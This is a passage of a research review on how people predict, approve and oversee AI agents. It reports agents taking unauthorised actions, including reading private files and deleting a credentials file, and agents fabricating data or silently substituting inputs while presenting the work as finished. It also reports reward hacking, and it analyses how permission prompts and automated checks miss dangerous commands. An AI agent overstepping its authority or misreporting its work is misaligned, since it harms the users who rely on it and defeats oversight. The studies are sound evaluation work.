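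The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, which passed 68.2% of single runs. It passed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% all three times. If it had had the same 68.2% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 97% at least once and only 32% all three times. It therefore did some tasks reliably and consistently failed others. The 34% of tasks that it passed only once or twice are the most likely to mislead a user, because a first success can make the agent seem reliable at that task.

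Three successes are also weak evidence, because by the calculation behind the 3/n rule they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The 50% rate of passing all three runs has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. Barres and colleagues chose difficult tasks, keeping only those that at least one of four models had failed during development. Human professionals working alone passed 6.2% of the same workdays, although they were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times too fast. The test shows how much an agent can vary from one run to the next, but the 50% rate doesn't predict how often an agent would succeed in an ordinary office.

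Most of the agents' failures involved other people. They met 92.8% of requirements that posed a technical difficulty and 69.7% of those that depended on colleagues' roles and wishes. In one task, the agent played a television programming director who had to reschedule a show. In two of three runs, Astra rescheduled the show but offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

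### Staying within granted authority

Most tests would score the rescheduling as a success because the schedule was right. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores separately whether the agent finishes the task and whether it oversteps its authority. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there from the user's account.

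Access controls did not block the forbidden action in these tasks, and the agent could always finish the task without taking it. A simulated user was available to answer questions but never volunteered where the boundary was. The study tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each ran in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

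Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest, at 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and highest, at 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 in the same harness. Among the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, and configurations that completed more tasks did not overstep less often. Agents also overstepped in runs that failed. When a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, it searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps without finishing.

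Zhang and colleagues also compared overstepping under different conditions.

| Comparison | Runs with overstepping | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Action directly harmful or not | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent consulted the user first or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

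The ordinary pressures came from sources such as old notes in the agent's memory, files in its workspace or messages from other people. Users who worry only about hackers planting instructions in a web page would miss these. The test also found no overall evidence that agents overstep only when the action is harmless.

Unauthorised actions were less common in runs where the agent consulted the user, though 14% of those runs still included one. Consultation may not explain the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often on tasks where the boundary was obvious. The association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and area of work, but they did not adjust for everything that made a particular task tempting. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person may not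 do.

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' study came from a case where an agent had exceeded its authority, or was a variation on one, so the 19.2% rate applies to situations known to lead to overstepping. The rate could be much lower in a week of routine work, so the data don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The study may also have undercounted, because it counted only unauthorised actions listed in advance, and its tasks were short, with a five-minute limit. The risk is still high for tasks that resemble these. At the best configuration's rate of 10.5%, and if runs are independent, the chance of at least one overstep in 20 such tasks is about 89%.

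Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond this set of tasks. The agents that Barres and colleagues tested met 89.2% of requirements about doing the work correctly, but 74.9% of those about respecting other people's authority. With greater reasoning effort, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes another 2026 study, on coding agents. In its leading example, Claude Code was asked to clean up some files and deleted everything it found, including the only copy of a production credentials file.

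A user who picks the agent with the best ability scores will therefore not necessarily get the one that oversteps least. This is even clearer with confidential information. Across 15 models, Barres and colleagues found that an index of general capability correlated strongly with how well models met most requirements (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidential information to themselves (0.30). The second figure is based on only 36 requirements, and reviewers disagreed about these more than about the others.

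### What agents report about their own success

Users would avoid much of this trouble if agents could recognise their own limits. To test this directly, researchers could ask an agent to estimate its chance of success before and after each of many tasks, then compare both estimates with the results. The same measure of calibration applies to users. *CoworkerBench* includes a test close to this. Five of the evaluated models read 446 finished workdays, without seeing the list of requirements, and judged whether the agent had handled each day well.

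Four of the five models recognised only 22% to 38% of the failed runs as failures. In 47% of the lapses they let pass, the model's explanation never mentioned the problem, and in 39% it described the action that broke the requirement and called it correct. Every time the five models read the runs in which Astra made the advertiser an unauthorised offer, they all approved them. The models also rated work that wasn't their own, so these results don't measure an agent's confidence in itself. But they suggest that an agent asked to review its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

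A rough calculation suggests that such a review might add little. Suppose an agent fails 32% of runs, and a reviewing model detects 38% of those failures and never rejects a good run. An approved run still has about a 23% chance of being a failure, or about 27% if the reviewer detects only 22% of failures.

Agents may also present failed work as finished. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They recorded 48 runs by human professionals and 64 by agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes hid the reason. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read a file the user had supplied,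 so they searched the web for a different one and used that instead.

The user receives a complete spreadsheet or report with no warning of these defects. If the agent invented inputs but calculated correctly, checking the calculations would not reveal the problem, and the user would have to trace some of the numbers back to the original file. The models are more than a year old, and 16 tasks are too few to show how often current agents do this.

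More recent evidence shows that apparent success can be false. According to Metavert's summary of METR's May 2026 report, reviewers examined runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and rejected at least 16% of them as illegitimate. Evaluators call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Users who accept an agent's code because it passes the tests rely on the same sort of signal, usually without a team of reviewers to check it.

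### Matching an agent's abilities to a task's demands

Nobody has run these tests on the user's own task, so the user has to infer from the results how the agent will do on it. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to do this. It argues that a single score is like knowing that a high jumper clears 85% of attempts, which is of little use without the heights. Someone who knows that the jumper can clear two metres can predict failure at three. An agent with predictable failures would also be easier to supervise than a somewhat better one that fails at random, because its user would know where to check for errors.

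Prunty and colleagues describe agents and tasks in terms of the same 18 capabilities, which include kinds of memory, planning and social understanding. An AI model first rates, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much of each capability is needed to answer each question in a set of existing tests. An agent's results on those questions then give its level on each capability. People who do a job rate how important each capability is to each of their duties. Combining these ratings with the agent's levels gives a score for how well the agent suits each duty. The researchers profiled six AI systems and collected ratings from 410 employees in six fields.

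This division of labour is sensible because employees know their own work better than they know a model's abilities, and their ratings remain useful when a new model comes out. But the high-jump comparison overstates what the method measures, because employees rate how much a capability matters to a task, not how much of it the task requires. Sorting newsletters and spotting court deadlines might both depend mainly on reading comprehension. An agent would then get the same score for both, although spotting court deadlines requires much better comprehension. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether an agent reaches the level a task requires.

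A weighted average could also hide a weakness that makes an agent fail. Suppose a task needs level 3 on two equally important capabilities, and an agent has level 5 on one and level 1 on the other. This agent will probably fail, even though its average is 3, the same as an agent with level 3 on both.

To validate the profiles, Prunty and colleagues checked whether their method could recover the capability levels of synthetic agents, which they knew in advance. This tests whether the method measures capability accurately, but not whether the profiles predict success on new tasks. Testing that would require forecasting real agents' success on workplace tasks outside the original tests, running those tasks, and checking whether the forecasts beat a simple guess based on each agent's overall success rate. Even if they did, a profile of ability might not predict overstepping, which was unrelated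 to task completion in Zhang and colleagues' study. Prunty and colleagues say the scores can help users choose which tasks to pilot, but don't replace the pilot.

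## Experiments on predicting what an AI system can do

Most users will never see a profile of their agent's capabilities, so they guess what it can do from what they have watched it do and from what they know about people. Several experiments have tested such guesses by asking people to predict an AI system's performance, its choices or the time it would save, then comparing the predictions with the outcome. Most of these experiments used chatbots that answered one question at a time, so they show how people form expectations of AI but not how well people supervise an agent. Only one asked for forecasts about an agent working alone for days.

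### Judging difficulty by human standards

People who have to guess how hard a task is for an AI tend to consider how hard it is for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and describe it with a model similar to those used to score school tests. In the model, a person assumes that a system has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Because the person doesn't know how hard a task is for the AI, they use a blend:

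perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, the person correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI, and when it is 1, they assume tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for people.

Projection affects what people expect beforehand and how they react to a result. Suppose someone thinks a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would get 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right, while a weak one would get 90% and 20% right. The table shows how this belief changes under Bayes' rule after one result.

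| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New belief that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Success on a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Failure on an easy task | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Failure on a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |

People's belief in an AI's ability rises most when it succeeds at a hard task and falls most when it fails at an easy one. This is sensible reasoning about people, because someone who can't add probably can't do algebra either. It goes wrong if the tasks that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people.

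Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. They then asked 911 people to attempt ten problems each and estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving them, with a bonus for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person.

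On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the problems easiest for people and 65% on the hardest. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, half as steeply as their estimates for people, but should not have fallen at all. Like the invented mailbox user, the participants were accurate on average but wrong about particular tasks.

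ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and school mathematics is not agent work, so these errors won't be the same size for current agents. Whether the bias misleads users of agents depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for agents match those that are hard for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, suggests only a loose match. It groups tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them.

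| Time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Users are often right to hesitate before giving an agent a long job, but short jobs aren't necessarily safe either. The agents saw the screen only through occasional screenshots, so they couldn't reliably close a moving pop-up or check the result of an image edit by eye, which people do without effort. Fithian likewise found that, among short tasks, length is a poor predictor of difficulty for AI.

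### Generalising from one result

Users also have to judge what an agent's success at one task implies about its ability at another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making such inferences. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed chatbot-style language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, on subjects from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy.

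In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and collected more of those. BERT predicted fairly well when people would update, which means that people generalise in regular ways, though not always correctly. Participants who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which Llama-2, a model from Meta, then got wrong. Llama-2 also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but failed at a nearly identical one.

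Vafa and colleagues used a hypothetical case to explain why a more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions on each of the three subjects. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 100 wrong answers. The second model still gives 200 correct answers to the first model's 100, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

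To test whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. Each model got a score from 0 to 1 for how well its answers matched those expectations, with wrong answers weighted more heavily for more cautious users. For a user who delegates a question whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who delegates only when at least 99% sure, so that a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

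The gap at the 99% level is small, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on simulated beliefs, not on what people thought of GPT-4 itself. The result supports the modest conclusion that a model can improve without becoming easier to predict.

Dreyfuss and Raux later found similar errors with real answers from ChatGPT. About 800 of their participants predicted its success on one hard problem, then revised their prediction after learning whether it had solved another problem. Their regressions imply that a success on a typical hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's success. Their model suggests that people generalise between subjects they see as drawing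 on the same ability, such as mathematics and physics, but not between mathematics and literature.

The riskiest assumption about an agent may be that if it is skilled, it is also discreet, since skill and discretion were only weakly related in Barres and colleagues' test. A user who sees an agent write an excellent report learns little about whether it will send that report to the wrong person.

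### How people react to strange mistakes

One wrong answer can seem worse than another even when both are equally useless. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of human-vetted answers, so when it fails, it typically gives good advice on something the parent didn't ask. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is a mistake a person might make, but an answer about the best brand of baby food is not.

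The researchers found pairs of real conversations with Dewey in which users had asked the same question and received answers that other parents rated as equally useless, but one mistake was much more understandable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw understandable mistakes and half saw strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more.

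Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because so few people used the chatbot, the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher reaction unjustified because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange error is a normal by-product of how it matches text. The experiment shows that strangeness affects trust, but it doesn't show which group ended up with the more accurate view of Dewey. Participants also read other people's conversations and had nothing at stake. An agent's odd mistakes may deserve more alarm, since an agent can change files or accounts. The greater danger is probably a mistake that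 looks reasonable, because the user then keeps trusting the agent with work it does badly.

### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Much of an agent's work has no single right answer. In the mailbox example, one user would want a doubtful message left alone and another would want it filed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what an AI will choose in such cases. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy, with real payments. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on average for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which answered from a description of each problem, without tools or visible reasoning.

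The table shows the average results for three of the decisions.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

He and colleagues summarise such gaps with a score:

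r = distance from prediction to human choice / (distance from prediction to human choice + distance from prediction to AI choice)

If people predict that the AI will choose as they do, r is 0, and if they predict its choice exactly, r is 1. Across the nine decisions, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These values slightly overstate how well people predicted the AI's choices, because the formula ignores the direction of the error. In the betting problem, people expected the AI to bet more than they did, but it bet much less, and r was still 0.15.

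People also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Participants who gave away 10 tokens more than average in the generosity problems predicted that the AI would give 3 to 5 tokens more than other participants expected. This also happened in a generosity problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Another 300 people predicted other people's choices. They projected about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate on average because most people choose roughly as others do.

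Such errors can lead people to delegate too much. He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that a better AI can even leave its users worse off. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, and the user thinks the AI is half as far off as it really is. The user also has a safe default with a loss of 1, and working out a better choice by hand would take too much effort. If the AI is off by 2.2, the user expects delegating to bring a loss of 1.1² = 1.21, so they keep the default. If an update reduces the distance to 1.8, the user expects a loss of 0.9² = 0.81, so they delegate and actually lose 1.8² = 3.24 instead of 1.

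The errors in the table may disappear with newer models, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same AI's choice. But the experiment gave GPT-4o no information about the user, whereas someone delegating to an agent can state their preferences or correct it. Users may do neither because they assume the agent would do what they would do.

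### Predicting how much time AI will save

Whether to delegate a task also depends on how much time that would save. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual time savings in three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The system was a GPT-4o chatbot inside the survey page. The 24 tasks were simple, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note, and each took less than five minutes by hand.

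In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but were wrong about how long they would take with AI. Even the 7.5-second saving was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds across all tasks, although people copied 41% of prompts from the instructions.

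This is a between-subjects design, meaning it compares different groups. Someone who has just predicted a time might hurry to meet it, and someone who has already done a task will be faster the next time. Using separate groups avoids both problems, although 307 people took part in both samples. But the study can only show that predictions were wrong on average, not whether the people who overestimated the saving most also used AI most.

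The result is also limited to small tasks. If instructing an AI takes about 50 seconds, that cancels the benefit on a one-minute task but hardly matters on a two-hour one. The comparison also left out wrong and poor answers, which were more common among people working alone (4.7%) than among those using AI (2.3%), so it ignores a small benefit in quality. The finding may still matter for agents if users think of the time the agent takes and forget the time they will spend on instructions and checks, though Yu and colleagues did not test whether they do.

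For longer work, the best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 programming tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Cursor Pro was closer to an agent than a survey chatbot is, but the developers worked alongside it rather than handing over whole jobs.

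The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The same people made the predictions and did the work, so the error can't come from a difference between groups.

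The slowdown itself is out of date. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and its February progress report says that more recent models speed developers up materially (METR, 2026). The report gives no firm figure because the trial's method stopped working. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up (METR, 2026).

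A trial can understate AI's benefit if developers keep out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time on 30 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70, for an average saving of 15%. If developers keep 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, only 10 of the remaining 80 benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 6%. When developers run several agents at once, the time spent on one task also no longer measures the work done.

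TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, independently reanalysed the later data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts therefore seem to have been of some use in choosing tasks for AI. People can be far too optimistic about the size of a benefit and still have some ability to tell which tasks will benefit more, which is called resolution.

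### What researchers expected of an agent

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts about an agent from people who study AI for a living. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source agent software OpenClaw, the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

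Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors answered a survey about what the best agents of June 2026 could do. They knew the experimental setup but not the research questions. One skipped a question about likely failures, so some answers come from eleven people.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | Median chance of 30% | No: scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
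| Will it contain anything of interest to the original authors? | Median chance of 60% | Yes, a few minor findings |
| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will it get stuck in errors it can't resolve? | 9 of 11 expected it | No, it fixed all but one software fault |
| Will the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both papers were over the page limit |

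The coauthors were right to doubt the agent's judgement. It tested its best ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, dropped them within hours, and used less than half of its budget. They underestimated its engineering, as it ran hundreds of experiments and repaired its own computing environment. They disagreed about whether it could usefully criticise its own work, and the results were mixed. In its reviews, the agent identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it responded mainly by adding caveats.

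Two papers are too few to tell whether a 30% forecast was well calibrated. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of success, both would fail 49% of the time. The errors about engineering are more informative because nearly everyone made them. A user with the same expectations would watch for crashes and error messages, but the agent's weakness was in choosing what to test and when to start again.

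The forecasters were also coauthors of the study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may fail in different ways.

### Does experience improve prediction?

Several of these studies suggest that using AI does not by itself make people better at predicting what it will do. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. After finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them time.

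Yu and colleagues found that a little experience with AI made people's judgements worse. In their third study, some participants did two tasks with the chatbot and others did them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster on these tasks. A control group that had done no tasks at first used AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so the difference came from using AI and not from practice without it. The study took place in a single session, and part of the effect may be habit, so it doesn't show what months of use would do.

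Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux had a more hopeful result. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to an AI or a randomly chosen person, and learned after each decision whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

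More participants settled on the best policy when the researchers described the AI as a "black box" (73%) than when they called it Morgan and gave it a human-like logo (55%). With the "black box" description, 15% gave the AI everything, compared with 34% for Morgan. This sample had only 117 participants. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people gave the "black box" everything, but no more of them chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans.

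Some of the remaining mistakes may have been due to chance. If a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to the AI and 15 to people, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time, even though it is worse at easy problems. The mistake also reduced the number of correct answers only slightly. Over 20 further problems, ten of each kind, the best policy would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

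The studies most likely disagree because their participants got different feedback. Participants who chose between people and the AI saw whether each answer was right. Yu and colleagues' participants and METR's developers never saw how long the same task would have taken them the other way, so they could not use experience to correct their estimates. The study by He and colleagues compared people by how much they used AI in daily life, where nobody tells them what the AI would have chosen in the experiment. Deliberate training might therefore work better than ordinary use.

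When an agent's report looks complete, the user can find out whether it is right only by checking it, and may also be overconfident in that judgement. Repeated use therefore usually makes the agent more familiar without making its limits clearer. To learn those limits from experience, the user would need to write down a prediction before each kind of task, check some of the results against an independent source, and time a few of the tasks by hand.

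## Experiments on approving and watching an agent's actions

A permission prompt works only if the user notices a harmful request among many harmless ones. Several experiments have planted bad actions in an agent's work and measured how often people notice them. The results give rough values for d, the chance that a check catches an error, for checks made while the agent is still working.

### One dangerous command per session

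In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users on several of its plans to approve each action by its coding agent, Claude Code. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

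Anthropic compared this check with people's approval decisions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. This blinding matters because people who expect a dangerous command will read every prompt more closely than usual.

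Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The tester and the check judged the same command in each session, so easier commands can't explain the check's better result. Anthropic reported the totals and the disagreements, and the other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
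|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had reviewed every command alongside the check, and either could have stopped it, the number stopped would have risen from the check's 937 to 943, or 89.6%. The person would therefore have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. People would have stopped about 17 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted the rest, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too.

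Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but these results suggest it would not be enough.

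### How far the result carries over

Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so approving everything was a reasonable way to finish a paid session. Developers may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier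 work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general.

The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped but not how many safe ones the check would have blocked, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The automated check also let through about one in nine dangerous commands. Testers let through 7.8 times as many, so the check is much safer for the same amount of work. But a user who trusts it may run the agent for longer and give it more to do. If the agent then proposes eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many will get through as before.

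### Limits that nobody wrote down

An automated check may recognise a command that would be dangerous for almost anyone, yet miss an ordinary command that the user didn't want. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent did 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests were harmless but often left out a limit. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own.

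The products' automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 80% for Qwen Code and 93% for Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the actions the user had authorised. None of the three checks was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. The result for Claude Code rests on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its check approved 13, 10 and 16 of them in three separate rounds.

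Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which items the agent could change, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: limit unstated | Limit stated | Authorised actions blocked: limit unstated | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

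Stating the limit reduced both kinds of error, although the fall in Codex's wrongly blocked actions could be due to chance. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Some errors remained even when the check interpreted the limit correctly. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. It approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged their effects to be small or reversible.

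Writing down the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

Users will probably see a smaller benefit. The researchers took the limits from the tasks' answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, but a user may not think of a limit until the agent has crossed it. The tasks also came from a test designed to leave limits ambiguous. Still, the result fits with Anthropic's experiment, which tested the check on clearly dangerous commands that can be recognised without knowing what a particular user wants.

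### What people need to see before they approve

People may approve harmful requests because they aren't paying attention or because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the information in the prompt. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and 12 decisions to make about an agent's requests in email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor detailed records when the user had allowed only totals.

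| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

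Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each kind of prompt had only 20 users, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

These volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two groups judged different requests, but the volunteers also had nothing else to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game with the same problem. Across some 409,000 approve-or-deny decisions, the average player missed about a third of threats, but players had much more reason to be vigilant than they would at work, because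 they knew they were being tested and 34% of the commands were threats.

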